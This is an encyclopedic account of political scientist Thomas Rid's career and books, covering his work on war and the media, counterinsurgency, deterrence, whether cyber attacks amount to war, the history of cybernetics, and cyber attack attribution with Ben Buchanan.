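# Thomas Rid: career and main works, from Humboldt University Berlin to Johns Hopkins SAIS

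## Education and research posts in Berlin, Paris, Washington, Jerusalem and Konstanz, 1997 to 2011

Thomas Rid (born 1975) is a German political scientist who writes about information technology in conflict. He is professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. The field covers how states and armed groups use or threaten force for political ends. Most readers know Rid for his later work on whether politically motivated cyber attacks (deliberate intrusions into, or disruption of, computer systems) amount to war, and on how states use disinformation. Until 2011 he wrote mostly about armies, reporters and insurgents.

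Rid studied social and political science at Humboldt University in Berlin from 1997 to 2002, with one year at the London School of Economics, according to *Thomas Rid*, the University of Konstanz's profile of him as a former fellow. His teachers at Humboldt included Herfried Münkler, a political theorist who writes on war. From 2003 to 2005, Rid held a scholarship from the Fritz Thyssen Foundation, a private German research funder, at Humboldt and at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs), a government-funded think tank. He wrote his dissertation and his first book at SWP, according to his biography for a 2017 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. Humboldt awarded him the doctorate in 2006, and he held a series of short appointments over the next five years.

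| Years | Institution | Rid's post | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | American Academy in Berlin | Foreign policy coordinator | Private centre for German-American exchange |
| 2006–07 | Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), Paris | Visiting fellow | Foreign policy think tank |
| 2007–08 | RAND Corporation, Washington | Visiting fellow | Non-profit think tank with roots in military research |
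| 2008–09 | SAIS, Washington | Fellow | University school of international affairs |
| 2009 | Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, Washington | Public policy scholar | Research institute with a charter from Congress |
| 2009–10 | Hebrew University and Shalem Center, Jerusalem | Visiting scholar | A university and a private research institute |
| 2010–11 | University of Konstanz | Fellow, Institute for Advanced Study | University institute for visiting researchers |

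These dates come from Konstanz, and the one for SAIS is doubtful. When SAIS later appointed Rid professor, it announced that he had been a visiting scholar at its Center for Transatlantic Relations from 2007 to 2008; LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organisations, keeps a copy of the announcement. But *War 2.0*, a Deutsche Welle article of 31 March 2009, introduced him as a security expert at the same centre, which fits the Konstanz date better. He may have been at SAIS in both years, while also at RAND in the first.

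### Armies, reporters and the web

In late summer 2002 the Pentagon was considering whether to give the press an inside view of the coming invasion of Iraq. It decided to embed reporters, who lived and travelled with military units and filed their stories from there. Many observers denounced the programme as a new and more sophisticated form of propaganda, assuming that the US military had become good at managing the news. In *War and Media Operations*, Rid (2007) tested that assumption by retracing what the military had learned about the press in each of its wars since Vietnam.

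Rid took his account of how an army learns from management research. Routledge's chapter summaries for *War and Media Operations* describe a spiral model in which pressures from outside and inside the organisation drive change and four forms of institutional memory hold the results. Rid separates experiential, conceptual and systemic learning according to the level of the hierarchy that creates, stores and uses the new knowledge. The distinction matters because what an officer learns in the field may never reach the manuals, and planners may not read everything in them. For Iraq, he therefore looked first at what the written doctrine on public affairs contained when the war began, and then at whether the planners had used it.

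The military's learning began badly after Vietnam, when many soldiers came home convinced that press coverage had betrayed the army and lost the war. Rid considers this poor history, but the belief was highly influential and led the military to keep the press out. In Grenada in 1983, the military denied reporters access. For Panama in 1989, it organised a pool, a small group of journalists who share their material with the rest of the press, but planned it poorly. Control stayed tight in the Persian Gulf War of 1991, where the Army and the Marine Corps differed markedly in how well they understood the media.

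The rule then loosened over a decade of smaller operations. Events in Somalia showed that both the media and the enemy could get inside the American decision loop, the cycle in which commanders observe events, decide and act. Officers tried various responses to the new conditions in the Balkans, and in Afghanistan they somewhat reluctantly tested placing reporters with units.

Rid concluded that the Iraq programme originated in the middle of the hierarchy, in informal "communities of practice" among officers who dealt with these problems every day, and not, as critics held, in a cunning plan by politicians or senior generals to co-opt the press. The military followed slowly, because media technology and its adversaries' skill with the media had changed. Despite detailed planning, units on the ground improvised to a surprising degree.

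Rid relied heavily on interviews with the military's own planners and decision makers, who are the people most likely to know where the idea started but also have the most reason to claim it. His account of the policy's origins also leaves open how it affected the news. *Controlling the Media in Iraq* quotes the commentator Marvin Kalb, who saw embedding as part of a White House strategy to sell the war. The same article reports that the few systematic studies of the coverage found an insider's view of military life and very little of the Iraqi experience of the war. Those studies and Rid's account can both be right, because a programme that nobody designed as propaganda can still narrow what the public at home sees.

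Rid devoted the book's last chapter to terrorist networks. He argued that they could use their enemy's communications infrastructure for their own learning cycles, a "parasitic" kind of adaptation, and that their loose, bottom-up structure helped them do it. The US military had improved but still lagged behind.

By the time the book appeared, Rid was already studying the problem on the web. In October 2006 the German tabloid *Bild* printed photographs of German soldiers in Afghanistan posing with human bones, including a skull used as a trophy. In *Les photos du "caporal stratégique"*, Rid (2006) used the scandal to explain how new media change war. The text, available on Ifri's website, takes up the American general Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal". Military thinkers usually separate the strategic level of war, where governments decide, from the operational level of the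 campaign and the tactical level of small units. A corporal with a digital camera acts at the tactical level but can cause trouble at the strategic level.

At Ifri, Rid wrote with Marc Hecker, a security researcher who is now the institute's executive director. Their study *Communication en opérations extérieures* (Hecker and Rid, 2009), which the French defence ministry's social science centre commissioned from Ifri, examined how media treatment of military operations abroad had changed. Their book *War 2.0* came out the same year. Rid had tried out its central idea in an earlier article with the same title, in which, according to Ifri's summary, he argued that the web's organising principles increasingly governed "the management of violence".

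*War 2.0* (Rid and Hecker, 2009) connected two developments that most people had treated separately. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the web recovered as a medium that ordinary users wrote as well as read. After 2003, when the plan for a lean, computerised American force faltered in Iraq, the military returned to counterinsurgency, meaning military and political action by a government or occupying force against an armed rebellion. Rid and Hecker saw a growing public dimension in both. They argued that in counterinsurgency the outcome depends on the local population, the "centre of gravity", while opinion at home becomes the critical weakness, so anyone who can reach those publics cheaply gains a weapon. In the 1990s journalists had a near monopoly on war reporting, Rid told Deutsche Welle, but by the time the book appeared, soldiers alone were writing nearly 2,000 blogs.

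To show how both sides adapted, Rid and Hecker gave a chapter each to the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, and to Hezbollah, the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The chapters on the armies mostly cover their public affairs policies. Their opponents used the web more broadly, to advertise a cause, mobilise followers and carry out operations. But Rid and Hecker thought the same technology also had serious drawbacks for insurgents and terrorists.

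James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, strongly disliked the book. Writing in *Army Magazine*, he complained that a claim about the changing character of conflict needs a theory of war that can explain behaviour and predict outcomes, and that Rid and Hecker had none. He also called the case studies lazy, arguing that three similar militaries and three similar militant groups could not show the range of what was happening online. He wanted the book to cover Iran and, above all, China, with its huge number of users and vast system of control.

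His point about the cases is the better of the two. The choice is defensible because these armies were actually fighting irregular opponents of this kind, but it means the conclusions about states rest on three open societies. Other reviewers were much kinder. The bookseller Schweitzer quotes *Choice*, an American review journal for libraries, as highly recommending Hecker and Rid's *War 2.0*, and *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, as calling it a must-read. The People's Liberation Army Press in Beijing published the book in Chinese.

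### Counterinsurgency and deterrence

In December 2006, a new field manual made the idea that the population decides the outcome of a counterinsurgency official American doctrine. Rid looked for the idea's origins in French North Africa in his own articles. He and Thomas Keaney, a colleague at SAIS, also edited *Understanding Counterinsurgency* (2010), a collection with chapters on national experiences, including those of the United States and Britain.

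Modern counterinsurgency doctrine is usually traced to David Galula, a French officer whose writings on the Algerian war of the 1950s the American manual quotes at length. *The Nineteenth Century Origins of Counterinsurgency Doctrine* (Rid, 2010) calls him influential but overrated, and treats him as merely a link between nineteenth-century and twenty-first-century doctrine. Galula had commanded a company in a minor sector with 15,000 inhabitants and at most 100 insurgents, and much of what he published in English had long been common knowledge in French.

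Around 1840, the French army in Algeria began using the *razzia*, a raid copied from Bedouin practice. Algeria had no fortifications, industrial centres or massed army, which were the targets European officers knew how to attack. Marshal Thomas Robert Bugeaud told the deputies in Paris that the only interest one could seize there was agricultural, so the army went after herds, grain and the people who lived off them. In one raid in January 1847, French troops marched through the night, blocked a valley's only exit and drove the villagers towards it. About 150 people died, and most of the prisoners were women with their children. In *Razzia*, Rid (2009) calls the tactic a necessary step in modern military thought because it was the first to make civilians the object of operations.

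Bugeaud also rebuilt the *bureaux arabes*, small offices of army officers who administered the tribes, learned their languages, heard complaints and gathered intelligence. In 1866 there were 206 such officers on the official lists. Rid saw the raids and the bureaus as two parts of the same policy. The doctrine matured under General Joseph-Simon Galliéni, who took over a rebellious Madagascar in September 1896. He divided the central province into districts, gave each commander both military and civil powers, and extended control outward from secured areas like an oil slick. By the end of the year he had reopened the routes between the capital and the ports.

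Rid firmly believes that Galula had read some of this work, but his evidence is circumstantial. Galliéni's disciple Hubert Lyautey was famous when Galula was a cadet, Galula briefly met one of Lyautey's followers, and Galula and Galliéni both use the image of an oil slick to describe the same method. This is good evidence of a shared tradition, but weaker evidence of a particular line of descent. The starting date is also debatable. According to Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic thought, historians generally look further back, to the Peninsular War of 1807 to 1814. Historians of colonial Algeria such as Benjamin Brower and Olivier Le Cour Grandmaison see nothing progressive in Bugeaud's thinking. Rid acknowledges the killing and writes of "indiscriminate slaughter", but his claim is about where an idea came from and doesn't depend on a favourable judgement of Bugeaud.

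Colonial wars of this sort seldom ended in a clear victory, and from about 2009 Rid studied what purpose force serves in such conditions. The Wilson Center's *Thomas Rid* page lists his project there as "The Utility of Deterrence. Norms and Political Violence". He continued this work in Jerusalem and then in Konstanz. There, in *Determent. Beyond Victory*, he borrowed the word "determent" from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to describe how force serves as an example to others when a state uses it rather than only threatens it.

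Rid published the main result, *Deterrence Beyond the State* (2012), after he had moved to King's College London and begun to write on cyber attacks. In Cold War theory, any attack means that deterrence has failed. Rid argued that this theory could not explain Israel's dealings with armed groups and suggested using the philosophy of law instead. Police and courts never eliminate crime, but they punish it often enough to maintain a norm. Similarly, Rid wrote, an Israeli offensive sets the rules in one burst of violence, and smaller reprisals then maintain them if they are swift, certain and measured. Militants learn roughly how Israel will respond to each act and can restrain themselves accordingly. On this view, using force is part of deterrence, which succeeds when it reduces violence, though it never ends it.

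In the article's conclusion, Rid acknowledges several difficulties. A group that accepts the rules may be unable to impose them on its rivals, as Hamas could not always restrain Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Offenders look for loopholes. Military success can also encourage a political passivity that "may come to cost the democratic Jewish state dearly". The worst problem for the theory is that it is very hard to know whether deterrence is working. Itai Brun, the brigadier general who ran the Israeli military's think tank, answered with the Hebrew word for quiet when Rid asked him for the evidence.

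After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli think tank Molad argued that deterrence by punishment does not suit an opponent determined to change the status quo, because nobody can determine what punishment would be enough. Molad was criticizing Israeli policy, but its argument also bears on the main weakness Rid had already found in his own model, which is that quiet may mean either that an enemy has accepted the rules or that it is preparing to break them.

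## King's College London: whether cyber attacks are war, and the history of cybernetics

According to the University of Konstanz, Rid joined the Department of War Studies at King's College London in 2011 as a Reader, a British rank just below professor. He was still a Reader in September 2013, when he presented a new book at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He later became professor of security studies at King's and held that chair until he left for Johns Hopkins.

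In the transcript of that evening, Brookings Institution's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place, or Will It?* (2013), Rid explains why he wrote the book. His head of department used to introduce him to colleagues as "our cyber war expert", and Rid cringed every time, because those colleagues studied the Battle of the Somme, while his own subject might be only a metaphor. He wanted a way to tell real war from metaphor.

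He had made a first attempt in an article, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (Rid, 2012), which went online in October 2011, just after his fellowship in Konstanz ended. By then, Leon Panetta, as director of the CIA, had warned Congress that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyber attack, and *Vanity Fair* had called the computer worm Stuxnet the Hiroshima of cyber war. Rid took his title from Jean Giraudoux's 1935 play *The Trojan War Will Not Take Place*, in which the Trojan commander Hector tries to prevent the war and fails.

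### The argument

Rid began with a definition. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* is still the starting point for most strategic theory, called war an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. Rid drew three conditions from Clausewitz, and an act of war must meet all of them:

- It is violent, which for Rid means that it could kill somebody, even if it does not.
- It is instrumental, a means of making the enemy change its behaviour.
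- It is political. It serves a larger purpose, and at some point one side claims the act or others can pin it on that side.

The second half of the last condition is Rid's addition more than Clausewitz's, and critics went after it.

Rid then went through the known cases and found none that met all three conditions, usually because the attacks weren't violent. In a *Foreign Policy* article quoted in The Dish's *Stop Worrying About Cyber Warfare?* (2012), he wrote that no cyber attack had injured a person or damaged a building. Without violence, he argued, "war" is only a metaphor, as in the wars on obesity and cancer, though obesity and cancer do kill people.

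Rid argued that every politically motivated cyber attack is a sophisticated version of sabotage, espionage or subversion, all very old activities, and he proposed these terms in place of "war". Sabotage is a deliberate attempt to weaken or disable an economic or military system, and is aimed mainly at things. Espionage is the penetration of an adversary's system to extract protected information. Subversion is the deliberate undermining of an established authority's legitimacy, and is aimed mainly at people's loyalties.

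The strength of this argument depends on the cases. The oldest is a 1982 explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, which Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, attributed to software rigged by the CIA. It would have been a violent attack by one state on another, but Rid doubted that it had happened. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it, a former KGB chief suggested that Reed had confused it with an accident caused by thawing tundra, and technical experts thought such a "logic bomb" almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

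The attacks on Estonia in the spring of 2007 are better documented. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with so much traffic that many stopped working. Some Estonian leaders compared this to a naval blockade, but the attacks met none of Rid's three criteria for an act of war. Blocking websites threatened nobody's life, the attacks looked more like an angry protest than an attempt to win a specific concession, and no government openly took responsibility.

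Stuxnet is a much harder case for Rid. It damaged machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, called it the only known cyber attack to have damaged physical infrastructure. Its purpose was plainly political. But it hurt nobody, and its makers designed it to stay hidden, lowering the plant's efficiency instead of wrecking it. A government that does not know it is under attack cannot give in to the attacker's demands, so Stuxnet weakened Iran's programme without compelling Iran to do anything. No state admitted responsibility. Rid classed it as sabotage. That seems right, though it means that one state's physical damage to another's most sensitive facility falls short of war largely because nobody was close enough to be at risk.

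### From less war to less violence

Rid's 2013 book went further than the article, arguing that "a computer-enabled assault on violence itself" is taking place (quoted in Chauvin 2016, *Book Review*). He meant that computers let states and activists carry out sabotage, espionage and subversion with less physical force than before.

At Brookings, he began with sabotage. A striker who threw a wrench into a machine broke it, but in 2012 attackers sabotaged the Saudi oil company Aramco through its computers, very effectively and without violence. A spy who once had to plant a bug or recruit an agent can now often copy files from another country without risking anyone's life. And people who want to undermine a government can reach the public without first using terrorism to get its attention. This last point builds on *War 2.0*, where Rid and Hecker had described what cheap publishing did for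 insurgents.

Rid accepted that some code is a weapon. He defined a cyber weapon as code used, or designed to be used, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. As Chauvin explains, Rid separated generic tools, which anyone can get but which do little damage, from highly specific ones, which can do great damage but require money, engineers and intelligence about the target. This distinction undercuts the common idea that cyber weapons favour the weak. The label also has legal consequences. A program that can only spy is not a weapon, however much it steals, because the law of armed conflict does not treat espionage as an armed attack.

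The thesis that cyber attacks reduce violence is more interesting than the definition, but harder to prove, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Stuxnet may have replaced an air strike on Natanz, in which case it probably saved lives. But a government may also use a cheap, deniable cyber attack when it would never have attacked by other means, in which case no violence is avoided. Chauvin, drawing on the cyber policy researcher Tim Maurer, adds that the argument assumes attackers want results at the lowest cost, whereas terrorists may want bloodshed.

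### The objections

The most careful reply came from John Stone, a senior lecturer in the same department. In *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2012), he argued that cyber war was possible, not that it was coming. He accused Rid of conflating force, violence and lethality. In Stone's account, force causes physical change, and violence is the resulting damage, which can be to objects. Lethality is one possible outcome, but he argued that war requires only force and violence.

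Stone's example was a pair of American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town that made nearly all of Germany's ball bearings. The bombs killed 203 people on the ground in the first raid and 276 in the second, but those deaths were incidental to destroying the factories. Stone thought it absurd to conclude that the raids were sabotage, along with much of how Western armies have tried to fight since, but that conclusion follows if war means killing people and sabotage means breaking things.

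He also argued that typing can be an act of force. A stiletto slipped between the ribs takes very little force but does severe damage, because the blade concentrates that force. The stiletto is a "violence multiplier", and so is a computer that turns a few keystrokes into an explosion.

The Schweinfurt raid weakens Rid's argument less than Stone supposed. Rid's condition was that an act of war could kill, whether or not killing is the aim, and an air raid that kills hundreds easily meets that condition. The example does show that the same raid can be both sabotage and war, so calling an attack sabotage doesn't settle whether it is also war. In Rid's scheme, only the three conditions can settle that.

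Rid replied in the same journal with *More Attacks, Less Violence* (Rid 2013). He conceded that his article had left something out and added two points about violence by computer. First, it is indirect. Code carries no explosive charge and cannot touch a human body, so an attacker has to find a machine that contains dangerous energy and turn it against the people nearby. Second, it is "unqualified", a term from the Italian political philosopher Alessandro Passerin d'Entrèves. When a state uses force to uphold the law, people come to accept it and the force turns into authority, but Rid argued that violence through code can never make that transition.

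Rid used labour history to defend his idea of sabotage. In 1913 the Italian-American union leader Arturo Giovannitti insisted that sabotage meant disabling a machine for the length of a strike and had "nothing to do with violence". In practice strikers could rarely stop a machine without breaking it. Rid wrote that software makes Giovannitti's distinction workable, because an attacker can halt a process and leave the equipment intact.

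The history is good, but neither point about violence defeats Stone. A flood kills people indirectly, but an army that opens a dam upstream of a town has still attacked the town. Bombing from the air is also unqualified in Passerin d'Entrèves's sense, since nobody on the ground comes to accept it as law. Rid has shown that code is a poor instrument for governing people, but not that it cannot be an instrument of war. He seems to have partly accepted this. At Brookings he said that some cyber capabilities were destructive enough that they "may deserve the label 'weapons of war'". According to the publisher's page for Rid, a later edition of his book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* includes Stone's critique as an epilogue.

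Stone's objection about attribution was stronger. Rid had written that every known act of war had eventually been attributed. Stone answered that even if this was true of the past, it could not rule out a war of covert attacks. By September 2013 there was a possible exception, the chemical attacks in Syria, for which nobody had claimed credit. Rid called such cases very rare. At the event where Rid said this, Jason Healey, a former US Air Force officer who was editing a history of cyber conflict, said it had been pretty obvious who was responsible in almost every disruptive cyber conflict of the previous 25 years, because states get attacked by rivals they are already quarrelling with. If he is right, anonymity is a weak reason for not calling these conflicts war. Healey still avoided the word, for Rid's main reason, which was that a war without a single casualty would be a strange one.

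John Arquilla, who with David Ronfeldt had announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, objected in *Foreign Policy* that Rid had chosen the wrong threshold for war. In a reply quoted by The Dish, he pointed to Estonia, where 97 per cent of people did all their banking online. The attacks there cost many millions of euros, and he put the damage from attacks on an American scale in the hundreds of billions. For Rid, such losses do not make an attack war, because they involve no bloodshed. "We have to respect violence," he told the Brookings audience, some of whom had served in war zones. He thought that wiping a company's data was different in kind from hurting even one person.

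Part of this dispute concerns two different meanings of cyberwar. Arquilla's original idea was about the battlefield, where an army gains a large advantage by disrupting its enemy's information systems and making good use of its own. The other idea is a covert strike on a country's infrastructure without first defeating its armed forces. Boing Boing's *What cyberwar is, and is not* (2012) took Arquilla to be dismissing this second idea as hype. That reading fits poorly with his use of Estonia, and in OODA Loop's *Bitskrieg* (2021), an interview about his later book, he counted both as forms of cyberwarfare. Rid does not dispute the battlefield version. In a favourable review, the security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that Rid never argued that war would stay out of cyberspace, only that its role there was smaller than the alarmists claimed (*Book Review*, 2013).

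Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, titled his contribution to the debate "Cyber War is Inevitable (Unless We Build Security In)", but he was not an alarmist. He and Nathaniel Fick had complained that Washington could not tell threat from hype, and in *Separating Threat from the Hype*, McGraw and Fick (2011) traced cyber war, espionage and crime to the same cause, badly built systems. In a passage that Schneier reproduces in *Gary McGraw on National Cybersecurity*, McGraw argued that offence is cheap, so a country is foolish to rely on its own offensive weapons and should design software on the assumption that somebody will attack it.

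Rid agreed with McGraw that software is insecure but argued that this counted against McGraw's conclusion. Insecure software is easy to damage, but damaging machinery takes specialised skills, as Dale Peterson, an expert on industrial control systems, showed in the same round of articles. Lindsay's figures support this. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum excluded the existing staff and skills of the agencies involved, and the Iranians had made the work easier by leaving default passwords in place. McGraw's remedy is the same whether or not one calls the attacks war.

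Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, warned that the debate over whether cyber attacks are war could become "a purely academic exercise" that neglected how such attacks would combine with action on the ground. Lucas Kello of Oxford thought that relying on Clausewitz's framework was harmful because it conceals the danger. Cyber weapons expand the range of harms that are neither war nor peace, he argued, and scholars who look only for war will overlook those harms.

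Kello's complaint is fair to some sceptics but not to Rid, whose three categories all describe activity between war and peace. Lindsay made a stronger objection to Kello. He wrote that blockades, sanctions, spying and agitation fell between war and peace long before the internet, and that their political effect was usually limited. A threat to use a cyber weapon is also self-defeating, because a victim who learns of the weakness can repair it. Cyber attacks are therefore poor tools for coercion but good ones for activities well short of war. In his later work, Lindsay argues that cyber conflict is mainly intelligence work, which usually depends on secrecy and deception. This is close to Rid's position but better founded, because it rests on what the attacks can achieve and doesn't require deciding what counts as violence.

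Rid's factual premise that cyber attacks have never led to a death no longer holds. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died after a long wait for a blood test, and that a 2024 ransomware attack on its pathology services had contributed to the delay. The attackers were criminals after money, so this was not war by any definition, and the harm was indirect, as Rid said it would be. Chauvin had already argued that the record of past attacks cannot rule out a worse one. Rid would probably agree, since he told his Brookings audience that, despite the title, he was really talking about the past.

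### *Rise of the Machines*

After arguing that "war" was the wrong word for cyber attacks, Rid turned to the idea of "cyber" itself. *Rise of the Machines* (2016) is a history of cybernetics, the theory of control and communication in machines and living things, and of how people understood and used it over the next half-century. A German edition, *Maschinendämmerung*, came out the same year, according to *Mythos Cyberwar* (Rid, 2018), the German version of his book on cyber war.

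The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman. Its central concept is feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the one the owner wants and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Wiener claimed that animals, people and even societies regulate themselves in the same way, so one theory could cover them all. If he was right, the distinction between organisms and machines mattered much less than people had thought.

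Rid starts with the air war of the 1940s. A shell took many seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the pilot and aircraft as one system and tried to predict its path statistically from its recent movements. Their predictor never went into service, but Wiener took from the project an idea about the nature of life. Other engineers, working without a grand theory, combined radar, an electronic computer for aiming, and a fuse that set off the shell near its target. In 1944, guns with this equipment shot down large numbers of German V-1 flying bombs over England.

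The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby went further and in 1948 built the homeostat, a device with four connected electrical units, made partly from military surplus. When someone disturbed it, it tried one internal setting after another until it was stable again. Ashby thought that a brain adapts in essentially this way and presented his machine as a step towards an artificial brain. His colleagues were unconvinced, and at a conference in 1952 Bigelow said that it might be a beautiful replica of something, but that nobody knew what.

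Rid calls this gap between the device and the claim a myth. In his sense, a myth is a shared story about where the machines are leading, and it takes some faith because it goes beyond anything they have yet done. He doesn't mean a plain falsehood, since the machines were real and some of them worked very well. The book treats thinking machines, for example, as a recurring promise, hopeful in some decades and frightening in others, that believers kept expecting to be fulfilled in the future.

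The same pattern recurs in politics. In the late 1980s Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, saw that new methods of encryption would let strangers communicate and trade without revealing who they were. He therefore predicted "crypto anarchy", in which governments could no longer tax or police what people did online. Millions of people now use such encryption, but states still exist.

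The book ends with Moonlight Maze, a subject close to Rid's other work. American investigators gave that name to a long series of break-ins at military, government and university computers in the late 1990s, which they traced to Russia. The intruders took huge amounts of material and hurt nobody, so the break-ins were a clear case of espionage in Rid's terms.

By this point Wiener's theory has largely dropped out of the story. May's ideas owed more to cryptography and libertarian politics than to feedback, and the Russian intruders did not need cybernetics. The later chapters share little with the earlier ones beyond the prefix "cyber" and the habit of expecting too much from machines. This is enough for a history of the idea's reputation, but it does not show that the idea caused what followed. Moonlight Maze also raised the practical question of how investigators can work out who is behind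 an intrusion, which Rid was already studying with colleagues at King's.

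## Identifying attackers: the work with Ben Buchanan and other co-authors

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber attack, and on whose behalf. It is hard because intruders usually work through computers they have rented or hijacked, often in several countries, and can falsify the numerical address their traffic seems to come from. Many writers on cyber security therefore treated attribution as a technical problem created by the internet's design. They thought investigators either solved a case or reached a dead end, and that only redesigning the network could fully fix the problem.

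In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), Rid and Buchanan called this view intuitive and "not wrong", but too limited. They argued that attribution is a matter of degree and that technical evidence is only part of it. They also rejected the assumption that the evidence, once found, needs no interpretation. Ben Buchanan was then a doctoral student in Rid's department at King's and a certified computer forensic analyst. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published the article online in December 2014 and in print the following February.

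The Moonlight Maze break-ins illustrate their point. At first they overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. In early 1999 the Defense Department began to help, and a military task force added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Investigators needed this intelligence, in addition to the traces on the hacked computers, to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Intelligence officers call the range of sources an investigation can use its aperture, after the opening that lets light into a camera.

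### The Q Model

Rid and Buchanan drew a diagram of how an investigation should work and called it the Q Model. The Q stands mainly for "questions". The round part of the letter holds three levels of analysis, and the tail is the announcement of the result. They avoided a flow chart or a checklist because the analysts they met in focus groups were all sceptical of checklists.

At the tactical level, technicians work out how the attackers did it. They usually start from an "indicator of compromise", such as an address already linked to malicious activity or a program whose digital fingerprint matches known malware. Then they ask how the intruders got in, what they searched for, and whether earlier operations used the same servers or code. The intruders' working hours can help identify them. When American prosecutors indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) in May 2014,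 they noted that the officers' servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Language is another clue. The makers of an espionage program called Careto left Spanish slang in it. Both kinds of evidence are easy to fake. Mistakes can be more revealing. The man behind Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help, in a post that included his real name.

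Analysts at the operational level want to know what kind of operation an attack was and what kind of attacker could have run it. They combine the technical findings with other intelligence and knowledge of the region's politics, and develop competing hypotheses about how much preparation the attack needed, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, and whether an insider helped. Technicians are poorly placed to judge the politics, just as a bomb-disposal unit would be the wrong team to trace an insurgent network's money.

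At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts have to decide who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. The damage is evidence of intent, but it can mislead. A small power cut might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. Leaders also have to challenge the findings from the lower levels, and if enough is at stake they may order a second team to repeat the whole investigation.

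Findings travel in both directions. A tip from a spy may prompt technicians to look for an intrusion before any alarm goes off, and a new technical detail may overturn a hypothesis about motive. On the way up, the questions become fewer and broader, much of the detail drops out and certainty usually falls. Malicious code can show how an intruder got in but seldom why. A minister who doesn't understand this may assume that analysts who are sure about the code are just as sure which government was behind it.

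The hardest step is often linking a person to an organisation, because hackers don't wear uniforms that show whom they work for. Rid and Buchanan's best example is a 2014 investigation by the security company CrowdStrike. A researcher there used registration data to trace the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his photo albums. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which the researcher identified as the headquarters of a PLA unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, though they reported that two other leading security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into individual hackers.

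### Stuxnet, level by level

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, comes up at every level of the article. Technicians found that the code exploited four or five "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, and that it could hide inside an industrial controller, which no earlier malware had done. An espionage program called Duqu shared key parts with Stuxnet that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Stuxnet also verified its target to limit damage elsewhere. Richard Clarke, a former American counter-terrorism official, thought it felt like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers".

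The main clue for the operational analysts was how much preparation the attack required. The attackers needed to know the precise frequencies at which the plant's IR-1 centrifuges would resonate, and they would have had to test the code on machines of that type, which are expensive and hard to obtain. Probably no private group and few governments could have done this. Analysts also traced a version back to November 2005, so the operation had lasted for years. That version spread differently and carried a working attack on a type of Siemens controller that later versions did not seem to target, so the operation's priorities may have changed.

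At the strategic level, the slow, hidden damage suggests a government that wanted to delay a nuclear programme without giving itself away.

All this produces a short list of suspects. In the case Rid and Buchanan used most, Buchanan told the podcaster Adriene Lilly, the technical indicators had not been enough to accuse a government. The public learned of the most credible attribution, to the United States and probably Israel, from David Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter whose sources in Washington talked to him. Rid and Buchanan concluded, however, that only states can gather a wide enough range of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

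### What states make of it

The article's thesis is that "attribution is what states make of it". The worse the damage, the more money, skill and political capital a government will put into finding the culprit, and the better the result is likely to be. Buchanan explained to Lilly that a government also decides for itself when the evidence is good enough to act on, while police have to meet the standards of a court.

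That accurately describes how governments behave, but a government can be satisfied with an attribution that is wrong. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Attributing Cyberattacks* (2015), a blog post about the article, made this point by distinguishing "successful" attribution from accurate attribution.

On 19 December 2014, four days before the article went online, the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible for a destructive break-in at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a film mocking Kim Jong-un. The FBI published little evidence. Buchanan told Lilly that some security companies had their own data that pointed to other culprits, while other critics thought it might well be North Korea but saw no reason to take the FBI's word for it. The government eventually released a little more evidence.

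Rid and Buchanan had already argued that agencies, which are secretive by habit, should publish more. Details make an accusation more credible, allow outsiders to improve on it, and help other organisations protect their networks. They contrasted two American announcements. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, by then defence secretary, only hinted that Iran had attacked the oil company Aramco. The 2014 indictment of the PLA officers identified victims and described what the intruders had stolen, but it contained less forensic detail than a report on the same unit that Mandiant, a security company, had published 15 months earlier. Rid and Buchanan also wanted agencies to say how likely their conclusions were, as intelligence analysts do, instead of presenting them as certain.

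The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom another commenter on Schneier's post quoted, defended secrecy on the grounds that other countries will hide better next time if they learn how American agencies caught them. Rid and Buchanan accept that attackers learn from publicised mistakes, and their evidence about exposure is mixed. Careto's operators dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After Mandiant's report, the Chinese unit stopped spying for only 41 days, though its activity stayed below normal for about five months.

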